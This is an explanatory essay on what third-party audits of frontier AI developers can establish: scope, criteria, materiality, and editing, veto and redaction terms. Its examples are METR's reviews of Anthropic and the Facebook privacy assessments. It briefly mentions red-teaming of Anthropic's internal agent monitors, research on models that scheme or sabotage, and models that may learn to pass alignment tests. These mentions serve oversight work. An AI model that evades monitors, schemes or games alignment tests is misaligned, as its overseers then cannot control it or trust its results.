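# What a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer can establish, and what it cannot certify

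## What an audit is and who audits AI developers

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI developer, an independent body checks the company's claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

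Third-party auditing of AI developers is a new practice. OpenAI dates its support for outside testing before release to GPT-4. For some years, most outside work was testing of this kind, in which a specialist group got early access to a model, ran its own tests and reported a result. The work became more ambitious in autumn 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had just signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, when it started giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains have had outside checkers for far longer, and most of the vocabulary of auditing comes from those fields.

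### Three parties and four parts

An audit involves three parties: the company under examination, the auditor, and the people who rely on the report. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues list users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those people. (The phrase "third-party audit" counts differently. There the company is the first party, its customer the second, and the auditor the third.)

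Third-party audits exist because the people who need information about a developer can't get it themselves, and the developer has reasons to present it favorably. The auditor examines the company and reports a conclusion those people can use, but they usually have no say in the agreement between the auditor and the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that developers typically grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

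An audit has four parts. The subject matter is what the auditor examines, the criteria are the standards it is judged against, the evidence is what the auditor looked at, and the conclusion is the auditor's judgment based on that evidence. All four are easy to find in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. A risk report is a developer's own written case that the risks from its models are at a stated level.

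- The subject matter was one section of Anthropic's August 2026 report, on the risks of AI systems doing AI research.
- The criteria were Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk was low and the early warning threshold that the company had set for itself.
- The evidence was a private version of the report, along with extensive other non-public data.
- The conclusion came in two halves. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

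Without the threshold as a criterion, METR could still have agreed or disagreed that risk was low, but it would have had no fixed standard for reporting that Anthropic might have missed a warning sign. Assurance is the confidence that an audit entitles its readers to place in a conclusion. It varies a great deal, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for it.

### Evaluation, verification, audit, certification, accreditation

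People use these five words loosely, and companies' announcements are no exception. A bakery offers an example of each.

- Evaluation is any measurement or analysis of what something is like or what it does. Someone swabs the bakery's counter and counts the bacteria. The AI counterpart is to give a model a set of hacking tasks and count how many it solves.
- Verification is confirming whether one specific claim is true. The wrapper promises 800 grams, so someone weighs the loaf. For an AI developer, Brundage and colleagues give the example of a stated figure for the computing power that went into training a model.
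- An audit is a systematic examination of an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, which then gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the organization meets a standard. An inspector spends a day in the bakery, reads the cleaning logs, talks to the bakers, takes swabs, holds all of it against the hygiene code and writes a report.
- Certification is a formal statement by an authorized body that something meets a standard, valid for a set term and open to withdrawal. The organic certificate on the bakery wall is one.
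- Accreditation sits one level up. It is official recognition that the body issuing the organic certificates is itself competent and impartial. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting up an accreditation program for frontier AI auditors.

Evaluation and verification are parts of an audit, but people often mistake one of them for a full audit. If an outside group finds that a model fails at hacking tasks, that finding is useful, but it does not show whether the company would have held the model back if the model had succeeded, or whether the company is already running a more capable model internally.

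Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier AI auditing also requires the auditor to have deep and secure access to non-public information. This is stricter than the everyday meaning of "audit" and excludes most outside work on AI models to date, since by their account most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

### Checks by the company, by a customer and by a third party

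Most checking happens inside the company. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual internal process in two stages. Staff first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, for instance by giving substantial help with chemical or biological weapons. If it does, they apply safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody knows the systems better than these teams, but they work for a company that wants to release the product. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on safety staff to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Staff can also fall into groupthink without any bad motive.

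Customers check AI products for their own purposes. A hospital might try a model on its own discharge letters, or a bank might send the developer a security questionnaire. Such checks can be an excellent way to learn whether the product suits the job, but they are a poor way to learn about the developer's internal practices, such as how well it guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run without any safeguards). Few customers have the expertise to examine those practices, and it would be wasteful for each of them to try.

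Third-party checks are supposed to fill that gap, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions they can serve. In confirmation, outsiders examine the developer's own work. They might check whether a set of laboratory questions covers the steps that experts consider the bottleneck in making a biological weapon, or re-run a test on which the model scored just below a danger threshold. In robustness work, outsiders use their own methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. In supplementation, they provide the developer with specialist skills, or with extra staff during a busy testing period.

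Supplementation is barely a check on the company. The Forum describes it as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing tests in specialized fields or adding capacity. So when a developer writes that it worked with external experts on safety, it matters which of the three roles the experts had.

The Forum and Brundage's group also differ over how much outsiders should examine. The Forum's report covers assessments of models, whose timing and depth the developer chooses, and leaves broader auditing aside. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Their proposal is much closer to what most people would expect an audit to be.

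### Why publication is not enough

Companies could publish more of their evidence for anyone to check, and Brundage and colleagues think they should, but some facts that matter for safety can't be made public. Anthropic gives two reasons for this. Some information would be useful to malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is hard to dispute when a document explains how a model might help someone build a weapon. The second deserves more suspicion, because a company can call almost anything commercially sensitive and outsiders can't tell which reason explains a given redaction.

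Published test results are also hard for the public to interpret. A score means little without the exact test conditions, some idea of whether the result carries over to real use, and some confidence that the company did not soften or withhold bad results. Public documents rarely provide all this information, and it takes a specialist to use it when they do. Members of the public can't get what is missing by trying the product, because developers may use their riskiest models only internally.

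In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a serious opposing case, arguing that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but writes here for herself. She thinks third parties have a valuable role, but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She says the science of loss-of-control risk (the risk that people lose control of AI systems) is at an early stage, companies don't make structured, standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

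Cotra's point is a stronger argument against hiding evidence than against auditing. Where a company can publish its evidence safely, publication is better than a private audit because many readers may catch what one auditor missed. Some evidence will stay confidential anyway, and without an audit nobody outside the company would see it. Cotra's point does mean that readers should expect less of the auditor, who may offer an informed judgment rather than the measurement they hoped for.

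### The bodies at work in late 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

Apollo Research specializes in studying scheming, where a model pursues its own goal while hiding this from the people in charge of it. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists work from a 2024 study of six frontier models to a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

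Anthropic names SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, as one of its current partners for evaluations. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for examining how AI models behave. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is Miles Brundage's organization and focuses on how frontier AI audits should work. Staff from AVERI, Transluce, METR and Apollo Research helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the people proposing rules for auditors overlap a good deal with the people who would do the audits.

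Accenture is a large consulting firm, unlike the other auditors, which are small research groups. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which will include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. They plan to use embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the developer with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what these assessors should see or how they should report it.

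Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit these bodies' tests with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. In survey answers collected by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI lists both bodies, under their former "AI Safety Institute" names, as outside testers, along with METR, Apollo Research and a firm called Pattern Labs. OpenAI also says that assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch.

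### How METR's role has changed

In an early statement, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. It offered instead to run evaluations and to help governments or other auditors use the tests it designed. It was worried because some people believed it had official oversight relationships with all the leading labs and would raise the alarm if something was badly wrong. Such a false belief makes companies look safer than anyone has shown them to be. METR also thought that companies' reluctance to share access and information limited outside checking more than any shortage of skill or staff at METR did.

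Access then improved, and METR's *Updates* records how the work changed with it. The group began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and took its present name in December 2023. Early on, it worked mostly on testing what AI agents can do and on safety frameworks, the policies in which developers publish which dangerous capabilities they watch for and what they will do when those appear.

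METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October, evaluates Anthropic's argument that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models contributing to a later catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but not negligible. METR saw unredacted drafts for the review. It was examining the company's reasoning, which is a different task from testing a model. In a progress report the following month, METR (2025) announced risk assessment as a new line of work and said it aimed to report regularly on whether the frontier AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control.

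The first large product was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. The exercise covers companies rather than single models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of product launches.

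That report also drew on work inside Anthropic, where a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. The exercise ended in March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, done with a colleague from the research group Redwood Research, appeared in October. By then six METR employees had access to Anthropic's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

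METR describes its work as evaluations, incident investigations and other published assessments, and avoids calling itself an auditor. Even so, its review of the August 2026 risk report comes close to having the four parts of an audit: a defined subject, a standard to judge it against, non-public evidence and a conclusion, which was not entirely favorable to the company. METR still lacks much of what supports auditors in older fields, above all a settled method and an accrediting body. It also helped develop the idea behind safety frameworks, and now judges companies partly by the kind of thresholds those frameworks contain. That does not make its conclusions wrong, but METR is unlikely to question the approach itself.

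According to METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers outside the company therefore have to decide what they can conclude from an audit when they know the auditor's conclusion and identity but only part of its reasoning.

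## Setting the scope and the criteria

Before collecting evidence, an auditor has to choose the claim to test, the part of the company to examine, the period to cover, the criteria to judge by, and how large an error has to be before it matters. These choices determine what the conclusion means, and the company often influences them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of any assessment that uses non-public information.

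### Which question to ask about the claim

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires staff to test every new model for hacking ability before release. The developer runs the tests and writes a risk report concluding that its latest model poses low risk. An auditor could ask four different questions about this, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to all four.

- Did the company follow its policy? A yes means that staff ran the tests the framework calls for. The tests might still be too easy, or the framework might leave out a serious danger.
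- Is the policy adequate? A yes means that following it would keep the risk acceptably low. It doesn't show that anyone at the company follows it.
- Is the company's written argument sound? A yes means that the evidence in the risk report supports its conclusion. The auditor may have taken that evidence on trust, and the company may have left out evidence that points the other way.
- Is the conclusion true? A yes means that the risk from this model really is low. The company could have got there by luck, in which case its methods may fail on the next model.

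A finding that a company broke its own policy can mislead just as easily as a finding that it complied. If the company skipped a required test that was pointless, it broke the policy but may be no less safe.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes compliance reviews, in which an outside party assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework. A separate adequacy review would assess whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews when the paper came out.

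Compliance is easier for an outsider to review, because the company has already written the criteria and the reviewer needs no theory of how dangerous AI is. Homewood and colleagues also expect compliance reviews to improve behavior, citing research that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit. However, a company can make the review easier to pass by promising less.

### A true conclusion with weak support

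In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) agreed with that conclusion but judged Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate.

Anthropic's argument had three steps. First, AI research is the field its staff understand best, so automation there should serve as an early proxy for automation in other fields. Second, Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. Third, the risk from automated research was therefore low for the time being. Models had already reached the maximum score on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company based the second step mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

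The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Respondents who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as those who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" couldn't show that the chance was very low.

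METR also objected that the survey's title named the safety level Anthropic hoped to rule out, and that one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments on programmers' productivity had also made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

Five of the 16 respondents at first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But it disclosed in correspondence with METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one blank.

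One answer in 16 mattered because it came from one of the few people who had initially leaned the other way. Anthropic had also followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk, which could skew the results. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these people hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR published a second version of the review without this objection because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

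METR also found a gap in the logic. If AI systems ran all the experiments and analyzed all the results while people still chose the direction of research, the research would not be fully automated, but AI progress could still speed up enormously and bring the same dangers. METR scored each major claim separately for the rigor of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and that the risk was very low, but was "uncertain" whether the first claim was enough to establish the second.

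METR accepted the conclusion because it had evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and several months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field. METR says it would likely have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

This makes the agreement less reassuring than it sounds. Months of uneventful public use can't help a company decide whether to release a model, or help an auditor assess one that the company keeps for internal use. "METR agrees that the risk is very low" was accurate, but it left out the half of the review that dealt with whether Anthropic had a reliable way of judging such risks.

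### Model, system or whole company

METR's conclusion applied to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but not to Claude Mythos Preview. METR also did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Treating the review as a verdict on Anthropic would be judging the whole company by one part, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

They describe four ways this happens. The simplest is to audit only the most visible product. A developer also has research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than anything the public can use. An auditor can be right about the main chatbot and miss a riskier internal tool.

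The setup an auditor tests can also differ from the one in use. The same trained model can behave differently once the company relaxes a filter or connects the model to a new tool, so the auditor has to establish that the two setups match.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm inside software that chains together many actions over a long task. Judging a system by its model alone can also overstate the risk, since strong controls may keep the risk low even when the model has worrying tendencies.

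The last problem is that a company may protect its public service well but leave its model weights exposed to theft, in which case the safeguards the auditor found effective may provide little protection.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should combine information about models and systems, governance, and computing hardware. Hardware is included because a training run or internal deployment that the company hasn't announced still uses chips, so an auditor who can account for the chips has some chance of noticing it.

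They also want the auditing field to cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behavior, such as an AI agent permanently deleting critical files;
- failures of information security, such as theft of a model or of user data;
- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or AI's role in self-harm.

They checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms, and report that the list's categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This is decent evidence that the list fits past incidents, but kinds of harm that haven't happened yet wouldn't appear in the database. They deliberately leave out broader effects on society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

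According to Brundage and colleagues, company policies fully cover only one of these categories, information security, and partially cover the other three. An auditor who checks a company only against its own policy will therefore miss whatever that policy leaves out.

Very broad audits can become too thin to be useful. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, criticizes the assessments that Google had to obtain under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer privacy regulator. The assessor grouped search, email, YouTube and self-driving cars together and applied the same criteria to all of them. The public version of the 2012 assessment was 22 pages long. Gray thought such a high-level review served no useful function.

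Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing a whole company is hard and that individual audits may focus on one area. They ask auditors to put any narrow conclusion in the context of the wider company. Examining one area properly and saying plainly what was left out is probably the sensible choice for most auditors.

### Which period

An auditor may report on a company's practices as they stood on one day or on how well they worked over a longer period. METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered only the period from February 16 to March 16, 2026, and examined the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The privacy assessments of Facebook described below each covered two years.

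A long audit period lets the auditor see whether a practice holds up through staff changes and rushed launches, but the report may arrive two years after a problem began. A short period produces more current results, but a company that knows the dates could behave better than usual for a month.

### Turning a policy into criteria

Safety frameworks often contain promises that are impossible to break. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions. The company complies whether it consults ten experts or none. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing such clauses with commitments that state the conditions under which the company must act.

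A reviewer has to work with the framework as it stands, and Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do so. The one that requires the fewest resources is to grade each commitment as written. Outsiders find this easy to follow, but it leaves a great deal to the reviewer's interpretation.

The reviewer can also use a list of controls, which are specific, checkable policies, procedures or technical measures. Suppose the company has promised to keep its safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) accurate after release. The controls might include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing the possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls.

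A third method is to grade how well developed each process is. If a developer has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities, the lowest of five levels would mean little or no forecasting. The third level, a common target, would mean consistent forecasts that managers use in their decisions. The highest would require forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters. Homewood and colleagues warn that this method is likely to be expensive to set up and maintain.

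They also sketch three packages that a company could choose from:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm (KPMG, EY, PwC or Deloitte) | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | High-level documents, such as organization charts and board minutes | The same, plus process documents and staff interviews | The same, plus daily operations and technical systems |
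| Criteria | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A comprehensive set of controls |
| Response to a failure | No delay to any action | Delay certain actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package would establish very little. Homewood and colleagues themselves say that high-level documents offer limited assurance of actual compliance. A company could still truthfully announce that a famous accounting firm had reviewed its safety practices.

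Controls make better audit criteria, but staff could follow them, holding every scheduled meeting, without anyone noticing that the safety case had gone out of date. It also matters who chooses the controls, and in Homewood and colleagues' scheme, the company or a firm it hires identifies or designs them before the reviewer arrives.

### When the company writes the yardstick

Facebook's privacy assessments show how poorly an audit's scope and criteria can be set. In 2012 the company settled FTC allegations that it had deceived users about privacy. The resulting order required it to maintain a comprehensive privacy program and obtain an independent assessment every two years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessments.

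Facebook's management supplied the criteria. Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter that nine assertions, supported by 61 controls, defined its privacy program. PwC's job was to test whether the controls worked.

For the period from February 12, 2015 to February 11, 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had operated "with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information. But the opinion, which appears in Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". The public had little chance of finding out what that program involved, because more than half of the audit's 54 pages were fully blacked out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018).

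Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had been collecting Facebook users' data during that period. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *FOIA Cases* page dates the collection to 2014–2016 and gives an estimate of 87 million affected users.

The US Department of Justice made wider allegations in its *Plaintiff's Consent Motion for Entry of Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty* (2019). Facebook had promised to stop giving app developers access to data about their users' friends, starting in 2014. The department alleged that some developers kept this access until June 2018, and that Facebook was more lenient toward rule-breaking developers who brought in significant revenue. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

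PwC may still have been right that the controls worked exactly as management described them, even if the description left out what mattered. The public version does not make clear whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

Gray quotes a security expert who made a similar point about a certificate for managing information security. In the expert's comparison, the company designs its own high-jump bar, records its height and jumps over it, and the certifier then confirms that it jumped. Gray adds that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from problems that a company overlooked or failed to disclose properly. An assessor who starts from management's account will rarely find such problems.

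Gray says an assessment of this type would look very much like an audit if its criteria were detailed enough. The accounting profession had already published a detailed set of privacy principles, but Google and Facebook used customized checklists instead. She also cites an international assurance standard under which tailor-made criteria are unsuitable if they lead to a report that misleads its intended users. This is a good test for AI audits too. A company's own safety framework can be suitable if readers understand that the company wrote it, but not if they think "passed the audit" means "safe".

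The scope of the Facebook assessments was another problem. PwC left out companies that Facebook had bought but ran independently, except where they used Facebook's own privacy controls. The FTC wrote to Facebook in 2015 and 2017 to ask how the assessments dealt with acquisitions.

The government changed both the criteria and the scope in 2019. Under the new order, the assessor may not rely primarily on management's assertions for any finding. The assessor must identify gaps, list the evidence examined and explain why it is sufficient. According to an FTC fact sheet, the program must also cover other services that share Facebook users' protected information, including WhatsApp and Instagram.

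In 2021 the consulting firm Protiviti assessed the new program using principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports that Protiviti found Facebook had laid the foundations for improvement but had moved too slowly in several areas. This finding was more useful than PwC's, but the difference can't be attributed to better criteria alone, because the program and the assessor had also changed.

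Frontier AI auditors can avoid some of this trouble by judging companies against more than one standard. Brundage and colleagues want them to use regulations and industry best practice as well as company policy, and to define their own measures where the company's are poor.

### How large an error matters

Auditors don't report every error. The size at which an error starts to matter is called materiality, and an audit's verdict depends heavily on where the auditor sets that threshold. PwC's opinion on Facebook applied "in all material respects". According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, PwC's first assessment, in 2013, included a caveat that Facebook had given it little evidence of checking what device makers said when they applied for access to users' data. The overall verdict was still favorable, so someone who read only the verdict would have missed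 the caveat. PwC gave the same verdict in its next two assessments.

In its May 2026 review, METR published the scale it uses to rate issues. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the key conclusion, and a critical issue is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR rated the survey's small sample as minor, the miscounted answer as significant, and nothing as critical.

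This is much better than an unexplained "material", but the grades depend partly on what the reviewer knows from other sources. METR says it would have called some issues critical if it had lacked outside evidence and Anthropic had not supplied enough of its own. The same flaw in the same survey can therefore get a milder grade because the reviewer already knows that the conclusion is true. That makes sense for judging how dangerous Opus 4.6 was, but grades based on the company's evidence alone would be more informative about Anthropic's reasoning.

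## Terms of engagement: payment, editing and redaction

Even if an auditor asks the right question and applies good criteria, its contract with the developer can take away its control over what the public reads. The important terms are who chose the auditor, who pays, whether the company can edit, redact, delay or block the report, and whether the auditor can tell readers that the company did so. Brundage and colleagues want standardized terms, partly to stop companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor. Developers still negotiate their own, so readers have to check the terms for each report. METR makes this fairly easy by putting a short note on the terms at the top of its reviews.

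### What each right does to a report

Companies need some chance to comment before publication, because outsiders get things wrong. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, as long as this gives them no undue influence over the conclusions. A right to edit goes further. Suppose the auditors write that a monitoring system missed four attacks out of twenty, and the company changes this to say that the system caught most attacks. The new sentence is true but less informative, and readers of the final report can't tell that the wording changed.

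An auditor can limit the damage from changes to its report by publishing a record of them. METR (2026) did something close to this in May, when it released both versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix on the differences between them.

A veto also distorts the public record by keeping unfavorable reviews out of it. Suppose an auditor writes ten honest reviews, three of them unfavorable, and the company blocks those three. The public sees only seven reviews, all favorable. A note saying that the company didn't use its veto wouldn't reveal this, because it would be true of every published review. Announcing each review when it starts would help more, since people could then ask what had happened to the missing ones. The auditor might also soften a draft to avoid a veto, and a record of later changes wouldn't show that.

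Redaction usually does less harm than editing, because the report can show where text was removed. The right to delay matters most around a product launch, since a warning that arrives a month after release can't inform the decision to launch. Findings can also go out of date without any request for delay. METR (2026) published its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* on November 9, but the observations in it were from September 23, almost seven weeks earlier. By then METR had published an assessment based on much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment.

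All these rights are less dangerous if the auditor can disclose that the company used them. If readers know that the evidence for a conclusion was removed, they can at least treat the conclusion as resting on the auditor's word.

### Three sets of terms between METR and Anthropic

METR published work on Anthropic under quite different terms in autumn 2026. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* (METR, 2026) appeared on September 1 as part of Anthropic's system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and safety tests. On October 15 Anthropic announced a new arrangement with much deeper access. Five days later Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but under older terms, because they had agreed to do it before the announcement.

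| | Mythos 5.1 evaluation (September 1) | Misalignment review (October 20) | New arrangement (announced October 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Unpaid | METR takes no funding from AI companies | METR takes no funding from AI companies |
| Access | The model, plus information from Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Close to an employee's |
| Wording | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft; METR signed off on the final text | METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic | METR publishes its own results |
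| Veto | Text appeared in Anthropic's own system card | Anthropic had a veto and did not use it | None |
| Redaction | Possible through editing | Anthropic could redact any part and redacted nothing | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Disclosure | METR disclosed Anthropic's right to edit | METR disclosed both rights and what happened | METR may disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on the removed material |

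In September, METR's main protection was its power to refuse to sign off. This should stop a company from publishing something false under METR's name, but readers cannot tell whether there were smaller changes in emphasis. The evaluation is best read as a statement METR was willing to endorse, in a document that belonged to Anthropic.

The October 20 review gives more detail about how it was edited. Jurkovic and colleagues report that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's review of the text, and that their edits concerned minor wording, clarification and methodology. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not weaken the draft. It can't show whether the authors would have written a harsher draft without Anthropic's veto, though nothing suggests that they would have.

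The new arrangement removed the veto, but EconoTimes noted that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, on the French technology site Clubic, wrote in the headline that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators, which is right about METR's conclusions but too strong about its evidence.

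It is debatable how narrow those redactions are. In its November 5 assessment, METR described Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information in the post. An evaluator with an employee's access is valuable because it sees non-public information, so this right could cover nearly everything new in a report. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of its key evidence, which the September terms did not clearly guarantee. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

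The new terms also didn't replace the old ones everywhere. The Mythos 5.2 summary of November 9 again came from an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text. By that date, METR had employee-like access at Anthropic, and Anthropic couldn't veto its reports, but neither condition applied to the METR evaluation in that system card.

The pilot behind METR's Frontier Risk Report used another compromise, in which companies could redact non-public information or withdraw, but METR showed them the public draft as advance notice and did not ask for their approval. The right to withdraw works much like a veto over a company's own part of the report. It is less useful for changing a sentence, because the company would have to leave the whole exercise.

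### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

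These terms resemble Anthropic's October arrangement with METR, since both leave publication to the assessor and let the company remove material. With four assessors, OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss an awkward finding that two of them reached separately, and none of them is the only outside group with access. However, splitting the work by agreed scope could leave a question that no assessor examines. A reader of one assessor's report should check what the assessor agreed to examine before taking a subject's absence from the report as good news.

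A request for delay is formally weaker than a right to impose one, but an assessor that hopes for a second phase may find it hard to refuse. It would help if each report stated when the assessor finished its work, when the report was published, and the reason for any long gap.

METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, in 2025, gives some idea of what companies ask evaluators to remove. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on August 1. Sato wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone.

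He also thought company review was reasonable for this kind of output, which was public and "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That distinction is sensible, and it means the newer work should be held to a higher standard. Editing rights that are acceptable in a technical summary become a serious weakness once companies and politicians cite the same sort of document as an external audit.

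### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

Accenture's arrangements with Anthropic involve a fee, unlike METR's. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership in September 2026, it expected embedded evaluators to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. It also said the evaluators could report incidents. Each company plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity in this area, so not all of that money is an audit fee.

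Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but it is going ahead because neither exists yet. It deserves credit for saying this openly, and the admission makes it harder to present the arrangement as a model for the industry.

Accenture has commercial ties to Anthropic beyond the fee. It already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies expanded their partnership in December 2025, and Anthropic said the expansion included a joint business group, an Accenture practice dedicated to Claude, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff.

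Accenture therefore earns money by helping other companies adopt the product whose safety it will assess. An unfavorable report could hurt that business even if someone else paid for the evaluation, so pooled funding would solve only part of the problem. In its October update, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not seem to fully meet that standard.

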